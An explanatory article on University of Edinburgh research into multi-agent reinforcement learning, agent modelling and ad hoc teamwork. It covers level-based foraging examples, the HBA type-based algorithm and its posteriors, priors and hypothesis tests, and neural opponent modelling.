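# University of Edinburgh research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, agent modelling and ad hoc teamwork

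## What problem does the Edinburgh group study?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which two or more agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent can be a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a character in a game. Since the early 2010s, researchers in the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics have worked on MARL and the related subjects of agent modelling (predicting what another agent will do) and ad hoc teamwork (cooperating with partners an agent has never met). Many belonged to the Autonomous Agents Research Group, which Stefano V. Albrecht led at Edinburgh and now leads in Singapore.

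A small game called level-based foraging illustrates how the three subjects differ. Agents move about a grid and collect items of food. Each agent and each item has a numerical level. To collect an item, agents stand next to it and lift at the same time, which works only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. The group released the game as open-source software, along with a simulated warehouse, as Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, an overview of the group's work.

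In a made-up round, two agents, A and B, are both level 2. A large item of level 4 lies in the middle, and they can only lift it together. A small item of level 1 lies beside each agent, which can lift it alone. Lifting the large item gives each agent a reward of 2, and lifting a small item gives a reward of 1 to the agent that lifts it. Each agent has time for one attempt, and A has never met B.

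| | B goes to the large item | B takes its small item |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the large item** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| **A takes its small item** | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If one designer owns both agents, the designer can use MARL to train them together for thousands of rounds until they reliably meet in the middle. Agent modelling is the narrower task of estimating, from B's first few steps, how likely B is to be heading for the large item. Agent models usually predict actions, goals and beliefs, according to the abstract of a survey by Albrecht and Peter Stone that appears in the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *New survey article published in Artificial Intelligence Journal*. Even with a prediction, A still has to decide where to go. In ad hoc teamwork, the designer owns only A, which has to choose well whatever behaviour B's own maker gave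 B.

### The basic concepts, in one round of foraging

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, from what the agent has observed so far. "Walk to the middle and lift" and "walk to the middle four times in five" are both policies. The *return* is the sum of rewards an agent collects over an episode, which here is one round. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 2 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 1.2, so a large item a long walk away would be worth only slightly more than a small item nearby. The sums below leave out discounting.

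The general model for these problems is the *partially observable stochastic game*. It has a set of agents, a set of states (where each agent stands and what food is left), and a set of actions for each agent (step in one of four directions, lift, or stay put). A rule gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and each agent receives its own observations and rewards. "Partially observable" means that A may see only the nearby squares and have to guess where B went after B walked out of view.

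Now suppose that B goes to the large item with probability *p*. If A goes there too, its expected return is 2*p*. If A takes the small item, it is certain to get 1. A's *best response*, the policy that earns the highest return against a given policy of the other agent, is therefore to go to the large item when *p* is above one half and to take the small item when *p* is below it. A thus benefits from predicting what B will do. When *p* is near one half, a small error in A's estimate can lead it to choose the wrong item, while a much larger error may not change A's choice when *p* is far from one half.

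A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In this game, one equilibrium is for both agents to go to the large item. Another is for both to take their small items, since an agent that switched alone would stand in the middle and get nothing. (In a third, both choose by tossing a fair coin, and each gets an average reward of 1.) Taking the small items is *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that some other outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none. Here, meeting in the middle is better for both, but learning agents can get stuck taking the small items.

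They get stuck partly because of *non-stationarity*, which means that each agent's environment seems to change because the other agent is learning too. Early in training, both agents are unreliable. If B reaches the middle in only one round out of five, the large item is worth 0.4 to A, so A learns to take the small one. Because A has stopped coming, the large item is now worth less to B, so B learns to take its small item as well. Neither agent made a mistake, given its experience. If B had improved first, A's early experience would have been out of date, and A would have learned the wrong lesson from it.

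Joint training can overcome this, and much MARL research is about how, but the trained agents may not be able to work with anyone else. For example, suppose the grid instead holds two large items, one on the left and one on the right, and no small ones. Every successful training run ends with both agents at the same item, but the rewards favour neither side, so some runs settle on left and some on right. Pairing an A from one run with a B from another is a test known as *cross-play*. If the runs split evenly, the two agents miss each other half the time, and the average return falls from 2 to 1, although each agent was perfect with the partner it trained with. The effect also occurs outside toy examples. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which MARL methods led to good performance within the team but poor performance with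 unseen teammates.

### What counts as ad hoc teamwork

The same survey, which Edinburgh researchers wrote with colleagues elsewhere, defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of developing an agent that can cooperate "on the fly" with others, without joint training or a protocol agreed beforehand. Most of the group's later work relies on this definition. Researchers had worked on the problem for some years before 2010, when Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, and colleagues formally posed the challenge of creating an agent that collaborates efficiently and robustly with unfamiliar teammates on tasks to which every team member can contribute. The last condition matters because if B were too weak to help with any item, no policy of A's could make the pair work as a team.

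Mirsky and colleagues call the one agent that the designer controls the *learner*, and set out three assumptions.

The learner has no prior coordination with its teammates, meaning that nobody can assign roles or train the team together in advance. The learner may still know something about its teammates, from an expert or from general experience of the task, and the teammates may know one another. The survey's running example is a pick-up football match among strangers, where a player can guess that a fast teammate will make a good striker.

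The learner also has no control over its teammates. A cannot rewrite B's policy or change the rules of the grid, and it can influence B only in ways that B's policy allows. For example, if B tends to follow others, A can walk to the middle and B will come. Teammates may learn during the task, as long as the learner cannot alter how they learn.

The last assumption is that everyone shares a common objective. Individual teammates may also have other aims or different rewards; a forward with a goal bonus may dribble when a pass would be better. The survey is less clear about how far those aims may diverge. Its statement of the assumption rules out extra objectives that conflict with the common task, but its later discussion of variations allows individual goals that are not "purely adversarial" to the shared one. The foraging round falls between these two versions. B's small item tempts it away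 from the large one and can leave A with nothing, which looks like a conflict, but B is hardly A's adversary. The looser version seems more useful, since nearly all real partners, human or robot, have some interest of their own. It also makes the problem harder, because the learner can no longer assume that a teammate will do whatever is best for the team.

Mirsky and colleagues divide the learner's job into four subtasks and observe that most methods address only some of them. Agent A must represent what it knows about the grid and about possible partners. It must model its current partner, often by comparing B's behaviour with a set of *types*, which are complete hypotheses about how an agent acts. It must use that model to choose its own action. It must also adapt when something changes, for instance when B turns out to be learning or when a third agent joins.

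The survey describes a trade-off in how agents choose actions, one that recurs in the group's work. A planner can simulate many possible futures and pick the action with the best average outcome, but it needs an explicit model of each teammate. An agent can instead use a library of expert policies prepared in advance and pick one to suit the current team. This works better in large or continuous state spaces, where planning may struggle, but worse with a mixture of teammates that nobody prepared for, because a ready-made policy can't account for each teammate separately as a planner can.

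Some researchers have tried to lead a partner rather than only adapt to it. The survey cites work by Agmon and colleagues, who assume that teammates play a known best-response strategy and ask how the learner can steer them towards a particular joint outcome. In the foraging round, suppose that both agents have settled on their small items and that B always plays the best response to A's last action. A can go to the large item once, earn 0 instead of 1, and then earn 2 in every later round because B now comes too. Over *n* rounds A earns 2(*n* − 1) this way, compared with *n* if it stays with its small item, so leading B earns A more if they play more than two rounds. If B does not respond this way and stays with its small item, A earns 0 instead of 1 in every round it goes to the large one.

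*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a separately trained partner at the first meeting, without further learning. People confuse it with ad hoc teamwork because the two are similar. Mirsky and colleagues class it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents always receive identical rewards. Researchers train separate populations on the same fully cooperative task, then test an agent from one population with partners from another. The grid with a left and a right item fits this description, but the grid with small items does not, because B can earn a reward that A does not share. A good score on this cross-play test is therefore evidence that an agent can cooperate with partners trained in a similar way, but weaker evidence that it can cooperate with partners that have different rewards.

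### Who did the work, and where they are now

Albrecht took his master's degree at Edinburgh in 2011 and his doctorate in 2015, according to *New Faculty at CCDS*, a staff list of Nanyang Technological University's College of Computing and Data Science. His doctoral work, with the Edinburgh roboticist Subramanian Ramamoorthy, was already about coordination with unknown partners. He then went to Texas as a postdoctoral fellow under Stone, according to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Welcome to Dr. Stefano Albrecht*, and returned to Edinburgh as a lecturer. The exact year the group began is uncertain, but it existed by November 2020, when Albrecht described the projects of "our group at Edinburgh" in a seminar talk, the University of Oxford's *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020).

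The link with Texas lasted. According to the Autonomous Agents Research Group's publication list, Albrecht and Stone published their survey of agent modelling in 2018 and edited a journal issue on the subject with Michael Wellman in 2020. The 2022 survey of ad hoc teamwork had eight authors. Four gave Edinburgh as their affiliation (Ignacio Carlucho, Arrasy Rahman, Elliot Fosong and Albrecht). Three gave Texas (Reuth Mirsky, William Macke and Stone), and two of those three also listed a second employer. The eighth, Mohan Sridharan, was at Birmingham. The survey and the definition in it are therefore only partly Edinburgh's work.

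The 2022 overview by Ahmed and colleagues gives the best picture of the group at its peak in Edinburgh. All 17 authors are listed under the group's Edinburgh address. Besides Carlucho, Rahman, Fosong and Albrecht, they include Filippos Christianos and Lukas Schäfer, who later wrote a textbook on MARL with Albrecht, and Georgios Papoudakis. As well as work on teams of learning agents, the overview covers reinforcement learning for single agents, a method of secure authentication designed to withstand quantum computers, and planning for self-driving cars with the British company Five AI.

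Albrecht and the group's name have since moved to NTU in Singapore. The University of Edinburgh's staff page *Stefano Albrecht* (2024) still listed him as a Reader on 25 October 2024, and the university's *Research groups in AIAI* (2024) still listed the group on 22 November 2024. NTU lists him as an associate professor among its new faculty for 2026, and the current home page of the Autonomous Agents Research Group places the whole group at NTU under his direction. The move therefore happened between late 2024 and 2026, but the month is unclear, as is whether he keeps any formal tie to Edinburgh.

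The group's web addresses are a poor guide to where it is based. Its older site, on the university's domain, still lists the Autonomous Agents Research Group as part of the School of Informatics, which is out of date. The group began using its new address, outside that domain, before it moved. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Dr. Stefano V. Albrecht* gives the new address while describing him as a Reader at Edinburgh.

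It is harder to tell where the other members now work. In *People*, Carlucho lists his own students and a postdoctoral researcher who works on underwater robotics. Rahman, Fosong, Trevor McInroe and Balint Gyevnar, who all co-wrote the 2022 overview, appear as co-authors of 2026 papers in the Autonomous Agents Research Group's *Publications*, but that list doesn't give employers, so it doesn't show where they, or Christianos, Schäfer and Papoudakis, now work. A paper from 2025 or 2026 may be Edinburgh work, Singapore work or mostly the work of a third institution, which can be checked from the affiliations on the paper.

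Edinburgh researchers are still working on this problem. In August 2026 a conference in Montréal featured Assistax, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot assists a person whose disabilities and preferences it has not encountered before. Leonard Hinckeldey, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, led the work with collaborators from Honda Research Institute EU, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Reinforcement Learning Conference 2026* (2026). Albrecht and Ramamoorthy are co-authors.

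## How can an agent infer what kind of partner it has?

In the foraging round, A's best choice depends on how likely B is to go to the large item, but one round is too short to learn B's behaviour from scratch. One solution is to give A a short list of partner types and have it infer from B's first few actions which fits best.

Suppose A's designer supplies two possible types for B, a "joiner" and a "loner". At each move, a joiner steps towards the middle with probability 0.9 and a loner with probability 0.3. A joiner ends up at the large item in eight rounds out of ten, and a loner never does. Before B moves, A gives each type a probability of 0.5. The chance that B will go to the large item is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so going for the large item is worth 0.8 to A on average. A does better to take its small item, which is certain to give it 1.

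Now B steps towards the middle. By Bayes' rule, A multiplies its belief in each type by the probability of that step under the type, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Its belief in the joiner becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, which raises the value of the large item to 1.2, enough to change A's choice. If B takes another such step, the belief becomes 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9, and the large item is worth 1.44.

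### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, turned this reasoning into a general algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). Both were at Edinburgh, and they first published it in 2013. For a single partner, the formulas are:

```
Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) L(H | θ′)

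L(H | θ) = π(b_0 | H_0, θ) × π(b_1 | H_1, θ) × ... × π(b_t−1 | H_t−1, θ)

E(a | s, H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) Σ_b π(b | H, θ) Q(a, b | s, H)

Q(a, b | s, H) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) [ r(s, a, b) + γ max_a′ E(a′ | s′, H′) ]
```

The top two lines are the belief update from the example. θ is a type, P(θ) is the learner's initial belief in it (the *prior*), and H is the history so far. The likelihood L is the product of the probabilities of the partner's past actions b under that type. Pr(θ | H) is the updated belief, or *posterior*.

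The learner uses the bottom two lines to choose the action with the highest E. E is the expected return of the learner's action a in state s, averaged over the types and over what each type might do next. Q is the return for one pair of actions, which is the immediate reward r plus γ times the best expected return from the next state s′. That state follows with probability T. H′ is the history with this step added.

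E depends on Q, and Q depends on E at the next step, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions per step, which gives nearly 100 trillion possible sequences over ten steps. In all but tiny games, programmers limit the tree's depth or sample from it.

The idea of a type comes from John Harsanyi, who in 1967 and 1968 published a way to analyse games of incomplete information, where players lack some of the facts that govern one another's choices. He represented everything private about a player as its type, and assumed that all players know how probable each combination of types is. That assumption was controversial at the time, according to Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015). Their paper, *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, is a long analysis of the method, written when only Ramamoorthy was at Edinburgh.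 The method also uses Richard Bellman's equation for Q, in which the value of a choice now depends on the best choice that can follow it.

HBA drops Harsanyi's assumption, using the designer's list in place of the true types and the learner's belief in place of the known probabilities. It also doesn't aim for an equilibrium, the usual goal of game theory. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that if all players update their beliefs in this way and plan ahead, their play converges to a Nash equilibrium, provided that they never rule out anything that can really happen. But in ad hoc teamwork the other agents may not be rational, and the equilibrium might be the poor one in which everyone takes a small item. HBA therefore only computes a best response to the learner's belief.

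In the 2013 version, the learner keeps its belief fixed while it looks ahead. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues analyse, the learner works out how its belief would change in each future it considers, so it can value an action partly for what the action would reveal about the partner.

### When a type gives an action probability zero

Suppose the designer defines the loner type more strictly, so that it always steps towards its small item. B is a loner but takes one step towards the middle, perhaps to get round an obstacle. That step has probability zero under the loner type, so the loner's likelihood, which is a product, drops to zero and stays there. Even if B walks straight towards its small item for the next twenty moves, A will still be certain that B is a joiner. If B has done something impossible under every type on the list, the formula divides by zero and A has no belief.

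A simple fix is to replace the zero probability with a small one. Suppose the strict loner steps towards the middle with probability 0.01 and home with probability 0.99, while a joiner steps home with probability 0.1. After the stray step and three steps home, the loner's likelihood is 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0097 and the joiner's is 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009. A's belief that its partner is a loner has recovered to about 0.92.

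Albrecht and Ramamoorthy chose a different fix. They add the probabilities instead of multiplying them, and give more weight to recent actions. A zero probability for one action then doesn't cancel the evidence from the others. The weights also let the belief shift quickly when a partner changes its behaviour.

### The experiments of 2013

In the main foraging test, HBA and two teammates had to collect eight items on a 10-by-10 grid in each of 1,000 runs. Some teammates followed simple rules, such as going to the closest item in sight, and could see only part of the grid. Others used learning algorithms. A teammate also had a 0.2 probability of being "defective", which meant it changed type every 10 to 30 steps. HBA's list of possible types held four simple rules with unlimited sight, so none of them exactly matched a teammate.

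HBA completed about 83% of the tasks, compared with 73% to 75% for three learning algorithms that had no list (JAL, CJAL and WoLF-PHC). In completed tasks, its reward per step was more than twice theirs when it used the product formula and more than three times theirs when it used the weighted sum. Much of that lead presumably came from the list, since the other algorithms had to learn in each game information that the list gave HBA in roughly the right form. The result is therefore good evidence that roughly correct prior knowledge is valuable, but weaker evidence that HBA would beat a rival with the same knowledge.

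Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also had six people play all 1,000 runs over seven days. The people completed every task and outperformed even a version of HBA that always knew its teammates' true types, so better inference alone would not have closed the gap. The authors attributed part of it to people's greater planning power.

The experiment with the public took place at the Royal Society's Summer Science Exhibition in 2012, with 427 visitors aged 9 to 72. Of these, 186 chose Prisoner's Dilemma and 241 chose Rock-Paper-Scissors. In Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each visitor played one match of 20 rounds against HBA and one against a learning algorithm (CJAL in Prisoner's Dilemma, JAL in Rock-Paper-Scissors), without knowing which was which. HBA had a few hand-written types for each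 game. Those for Prisoner's Dilemma included tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

HBA's total reward did not differ significantly from its rival's in either game, but it played differently. In over 28% of the Prisoner's Dilemma matches, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with CJAL. Because HBA had tit-for-tat on its list, it could predict that defecting now would make the visitor less cooperative later, whereas CJAL had to gather examples first. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA's winning rate was 53.71% and JAL's was 43.98%, apparently because HBA detected changes in a visitor's pattern sooner.

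HBA's beliefs suggested that Rock-Paper-Scissors players used about eight types in a match, each for two or three rounds. This can't independently confirm that people switch between simple patterns, because a belief based on so few rounds may also change by chance.

### Three ways to form the posterior

Albrecht and colleagues asked when such beliefs are correct, assuming the true types are on the list. They compared three formulas. The *product posterior* multiplies the probabilities of a partner's actions, and the *sum posterior* adds them. The *correlated posterior*, which handles several partners at once, multiplies the probabilities across partners at each step and then adds the results over time.

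The table applies each formula to simplified versions of their examples, with equal priors and a long history.

| Partners | Correct belief | Product | Sum | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner always plays left; the types are "always left" and "coin toss" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| One partner switches at random between "always left" and "always right" | 1/2 and 1/2 | undefined | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
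| Two partners switch in the same way but never match | 1/2 for each of the two mismatched pairs | undefined | 1/4 for each of the four pairs | 1/2 for each of the two mismatched pairs |

The product posterior works when a partner keeps one type throughout. If every type starts with a positive prior, the learner's predictions of future play eventually become arbitrarily accurate, a result that extends Kalai and Lehrer's. The learner may still never identify the true type. For example, two types might both cooperate as long as the learner does, but respond to a defection by becoming permanently hostile, one with probability 0.1 and the other with 0.5. Even a learner that defects and meets permanent hostility can't be certain which type it faces.

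The product posterior has the problem with zeros described above when a partner changes type. The sum posterior avoids that problem but gives too much weight to vague types. Each time the partner in the top row plays left, "always left" gains 1 and "coin toss" gains 0.5, so the belief settles at two to one in favour of "always left" however long the game lasts. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the truth if, in the long run, the types stop randomising and no two of them choose the same action. They consider these conditions reasonable because learning agents usually explore less over time and near-identical types waste computation. The conditions look optimistic for human partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the list of types included both "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, which behave identically for as long as HBA cooperates.

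The correlated posterior needs the same two conditions and also lets an agent learn that one partner's type depends on another's. However, it requires more computation. With ten types for each of four partners, it tracks 10,000 numbers, compared with 40 for the sum posterior.

### Why the starting belief matters

Albrecht and colleagues found that the choice of prior significantly affected HBA's long-term rewards, even though a few observations can outweigh any reasonable prior. They tested ten ways of setting the prior on a standard set of 78 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. HBA had ten types, one of which was true, and it often identified the true type within three to five rounds.

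The prior matters because it determines the learner's first few actions, and the partner reacts to those. For example, one of the generated types cooperates with a plan until the other player deviates, then plays defensively from then on. A learner may deviate in round two, before it discovers in round four that it has such a partner. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the prior, because the learner could see how to recover from a bad start. In other cases it increased the effect, because the types differed only in the more distant future.

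The choice of prior also consistently affected who benefited. The "Utility" prior weights each type by the learner's expected reward against it, raised to the tenth power, so a type with twice the expected reward starts with 1,024 times the probability. A partner's true type doesn't depend on how much the learner would earn against it, but this optimistic prior still consistently earned the learner more than a uniform prior did. A "Stackelberg" prior, which favours types that do well themselves, consistently raised the partner's reward and the pair's total.

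Another family of priors minimises the expected loss from planning against the wrong type, and the calculation gives a bound on that loss. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) acknowledges that the bound may be incorrect because the calculation simplifies HBA's reasoning.

### When wrong types are good enough

Suppose a partner plays left, right, left, right, and the task is to choose the same action as the partner once. A's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeating". Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" at the second step, so A completes the task by then. If the list instead contains only "right, left, right, left", A expects to succeed at every step but always chooses the wrong action.

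Albrecht and colleagues call the second kind of list *critical*. With such a list, the learner can get stuck in a part of the game where it keeps choosing actions that seem to lead to completion but never do. To find out when a list is good enough, they compare the learner with an ideal version that always knows its partners' types. If the list is not critical and the learner only picks actions that the ideal version might also have picked, the two have the same chance of completing the task, ignoring discounting.

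A stricter condition, called *probabilistic bisimulation*, guarantees that they are also equally fast. It requires the two processes to move between equivalent situations with equal probabilities, which existing software can check. A type can therefore predict badly and still serve its purpose if it leads to the right actions.

However, the designer must know the partners' true types to run the check, and ad hoc teamwork assumes the designer doesn't know them. The check is useful for testing a list against partners that can be specified in advance. The theorems also cover only whether and when the learner finishes, not how much reward it collects along the way.

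### How an agent can reject its own model

A posterior only gives the probability of each type relative to the others on the list. If every type on the list is wrong, the probabilities still add up to 1, and A may be almost certain of a type that predicts B badly. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) devised a statistical test of whether a hypothesis is credible, without comparing it with others. They first published this work, *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, in 2015, while both were at Edinburgh.

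The test starts by scoring how well the partner's actions fit. One of its scores divides the predicted probability of the observed action by that of the most likely action. Here it is on the paper's own example of five steps:

| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Observed action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
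| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.47, while a partner that followed the hypothesis would average about 0.81. The gap seems to count against the hypothesis, but five actions are a small sample, so it could be due to chance.

To judge this, the agent uses the hypothesis to generate an artificial sequence of actions and measures the gap between the sequence's score and the partner's. It then measures the same gap for more artificial sequences, typically 50, to estimate how large a gap to expect if the hypothesis is true. The agent fits a *skew-normal* distribution (a bell curve that can lean to one side) to these gaps and rejects the hypothesis if the partner's gap is too improbable.

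The test rejects a hypothesis when its p-value falls below 0.01. This p-value is the height of the curve at the observed gap divided by the curve's peak, which differs from the usual definition. On an ordinary bell curve, it falls below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the centre, where a conventional two-sided p-value would be roughly 0.002. The test therefore requires stronger evidence to reject a hypothesis than the 0.01 threshold suggests.

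Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran the test on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. When agents acted at random, without reacting to each other, the test was right in close to 100% of time steps for most combinations of scores, even with 20 possible actions. One score failed when used alone because it compares only overall action frequencies, which over time look the same for any two random agents.

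The test did less well with partners that adapt. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but was inconsistent at rejecting wrong ones, because it observes the partner without probing it. If A always takes its small item, it never sees how B would respond if A waited in the middle, so a model of B that is wrong only about that response will pass. Letting the agent act at random made the test much more accurate against partners that followed decision trees. Accuracy remained fairly low against neural networks, some of which differed only very slightly. Random actions also reduce reward, so a real agent would have to decide how much reward to give up to check its model.

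### Types with adjustable parameters

Many behaviours differ only in the value of a parameter, such as how far a forager can see or how often it moves at random. With fixed types, each value needs its own entry on the list. A partner that learns, with three parameters of ten possible values each, would need 1,000 entries. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), work done entirely at Texas, instead lets the agent estimate its partner's parameters as it goes.

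After each observed action, the learner picks one or more types and revises their parameter estimates. It then updates its belief over all the types in the usual way. Revising only some of the types saves time. The learner can pick types with probability proportional to its current belief in them, or favour those whose estimates have recently changed most. Some types also need their memory rebuilt after a revision. For example, if a type is itself a learning algorithm, what it has learned so far depends on the old learning rate, so the learner may have to replay the history with the new one.

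Albrecht and Stone propose three ways to revise an estimate of a type's parameters. Two evaluate the type at a few parameter values and fit a polynomial through the results. One of these then moves the estimate in the direction that increases the polynomial, and the other uses the polynomial to update a belief over all values. The third method searches for the value that makes the whole history most likely. For example, if a type leaves its path with probability ε at each step, and the partner has done so twice in ten steps, the likelihood is ε²(1 − ε)⁸, which is highest at ε = 0.2.

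Zero probabilities cause a problem here too. If the current estimate of ε is 0 and the partner leaves its path, the learner assigns the true type a probability of zero and permanently discards it, even though only the estimate of ε was wrong. The method therefore requires probabilities close to zero instead of zero.

In level-based foraging, the learner completed substantially more tasks with the method than with random parameter estimates, even when it revised its estimates for only one type per step. However, random estimates are an easy baseline, and the true type was always among the candidates. The results support estimating a behaviour's parameters when its form is already known.

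### Who supplies the types?

Type-based reasoning depends on a list of possible partner types, and the main objection to it is that somebody has to write that list. If a designer can describe the likely partners in advance, they are not entirely unknown. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy themselves acknowledged in 2013 that writing types by hand can be cumbersome in complex domains.

One defence is that general-purpose learning algorithms are worse. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) argues that they often take too long to find a good policy or depend on prior coordination. The foraging results support this, since a rough list worked better than no list, even though nothing on it was exactly right. This is probably the best defence, but those teammates mostly followed rules close to the ones on the list, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly performance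 falls as partners' rules move further from those on the list.

A program can also generate the list of types. For their study of priors, Albrecht and colleagues used simulated evolution to generate decision trees and neural networks, but only for games with two players and two actions. They also cite work that extracts types from records of past behaviour, which helps if new partners resemble old ones.

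The learner can instead build a new type during play. The 2013 paper includes a method for this that assumes a partner behaves similarly in similar situations. Adding the learned type to the list did not significantly improve results in the main foraging test, because the hand-written rules already covered much of what the method learned.

The statistical test can detect that the list has failed, but it can't supply a better one. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that the learner could then fall back on the action with the best guaranteed outcome. In the foraging round, that means giving up on cooperation and taking the small item for a guaranteed reward of 1.

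These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. The method suits settings where people know roughly what partners to expect, and even there the number of types needed can grow quickly with the size of the task. Later researchers have tried to avoid hand-written lists, for instance by training neural networks to represent other agents or by generating practice partners automatically. Another option is to use a language model. *AutoToM* (2025), a method for inferring what an agent believes and wants, prompts one to judge whether, say, a remark is likely given the speaker's belief and goal. A designer could then describe a hypothesis in words instead of programming its action probabilities, but the inference would be only as good as the model's judgement of what such an agent would do.

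## How can an agent model others when it sees only its own side?

HBA updates its belief each time the partner acts, so the learner must see those actions. Once B walks out of A's view, A has no new actions to put into Bayes' rule and must rely on indirect evidence, such as an item that has disappeared.

### Seven ways to model another agent

Reasoning about types is only one way to model another agent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the field and identifies seven main methods. It defines a model as a function that takes some of the interaction history as input and returns a prediction about the other agent. The survey was published in 2018 and lists Edinburgh as Albrecht's affiliation, but he and Stone did the work at Texas.

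| Method | What it predicts | What it relies on | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Action probabilities | Observed actions and a chosen form of model, such as a decision tree | It may need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Action probabilities | A list of types | It can't tell if the whole list is wrong |
| Classification | A label, such as "aggressive" | Data, usually from earlier interactions | It is hard to update during play |
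| Plan recognition | The goal and some later actions | A library of plans or a model of the task | Most versions assume the other agent is unaware of the observer |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action | Beliefs about the other agent's beliefs, and its rationality | It needs a lot of computation |
| Graphical models | Action probabilities | A diagram of what influences each decision | It scales badly to long sequences of decisions |
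| Group modelling | The joint actions, goal or plan of a group | Often the team's structure, such as its roles | Members' decisions depend on one another in complex ways |

Policy reconstruction can be as simple as counting. If B went to the large item in six of the last ten rounds, A predicts that it will go there with probability 0.6. This ignores the circumstances, so more capable versions keep separate counts for each situation, but the number of situations grows quickly. If B's choice may depend on its last five observations, and each has ten possible values, A needs 100,000 sets of counts. If A tracks fewer situations, it may leave out whatever B is reacting to.

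Plan recognition suits longer tasks, because knowing a partner's goal helps an agent predict many of the partner's steps at once. A self-driving car can use plan recognition to infer whether the vehicle ahead is about to turn. The inference often depends on whether the agents share a goal, since an agent that steps away from an item may be helping if it is a teammate but feinting if it is a rival.

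Albrecht and Stone also describe *implicit* modelling, in which an agent's policy responds to others' behaviour without making explicit predictions about them. People can inspect explicit models, and different planners can use them, but an agent that plays the best response to a wrong model may be easy to exploit. Some methods therefore have a setting for how much the agent trusts its model, from complete trust to a cautious policy that ignores the model.

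The survey ends with nine open problems. Researchers needed ways to combine the methods, make them fast enough for practical use, handle actions that take time, and discover which facts another agent bases its decisions on. They also needed safe ways to probe other agents, since a probe can change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Agents needed to recognise and revise inadequate models, and to cope when others enter or leave. They also needed to model agents whose behaviour changes and learn the behaviour of agents that are only partly visible. Albrecht and Stone found relatively little work on partial visibility. It was mostly on games such as poker, and much of it assumed the designer already knew how likely each observation was.

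### Replacing the list with a learned vector

By then, researchers had begun to train neural networks to compress another agent's behaviour into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers. They no longer had to write types by hand, because the network learns from examples which differences between agents to represent. However, these methods commonly needed the other agent's observations and actions even after training. Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that poker players manage without this information. They can't see an opponent's cards, but a rising pot suggests that the opponent has a strong hand or is bluffing.

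Their two methods use a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a record of play into a probability distribution over vectors. The decoder takes a vector z drawn from that distribution and tries to reconstruct the other agent's behaviour. Training maximises

```
E[ log p(τ′ | z) ] − β KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )
```

Here τ is the record the encoder receives and τ′ is the other agent's record. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder's distribution q for differing from a standard bell curve, and β sets the size of the penalty.

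The encoder in the OMDDPG method receives the other agent's own record, while the encoder in SMA2C receives only the controlled agent's observations, actions and rewards, and whether the episode had ended. SMA2C's decoder must still predict the other agent's actions, so the encoder has to learn to extract information about those actions from the controlled agent's experience.

Papoudakis and Albrecht tested both methods on four simulated tasks, with five opponents for training and five new ones for testing. (This literature traditionally uses "opponent" even for teammates.) OMDDPG earned more reward than SMA2C against the training opponents in every task. Its better information may explain only part of the gap, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. With new opponents, OMDDPG did poorly in the two tasks that involved communication, as did an earlier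 method by Grover and colleagues. SMA2C earned more reward than Grover's method in over half of the comparisons.

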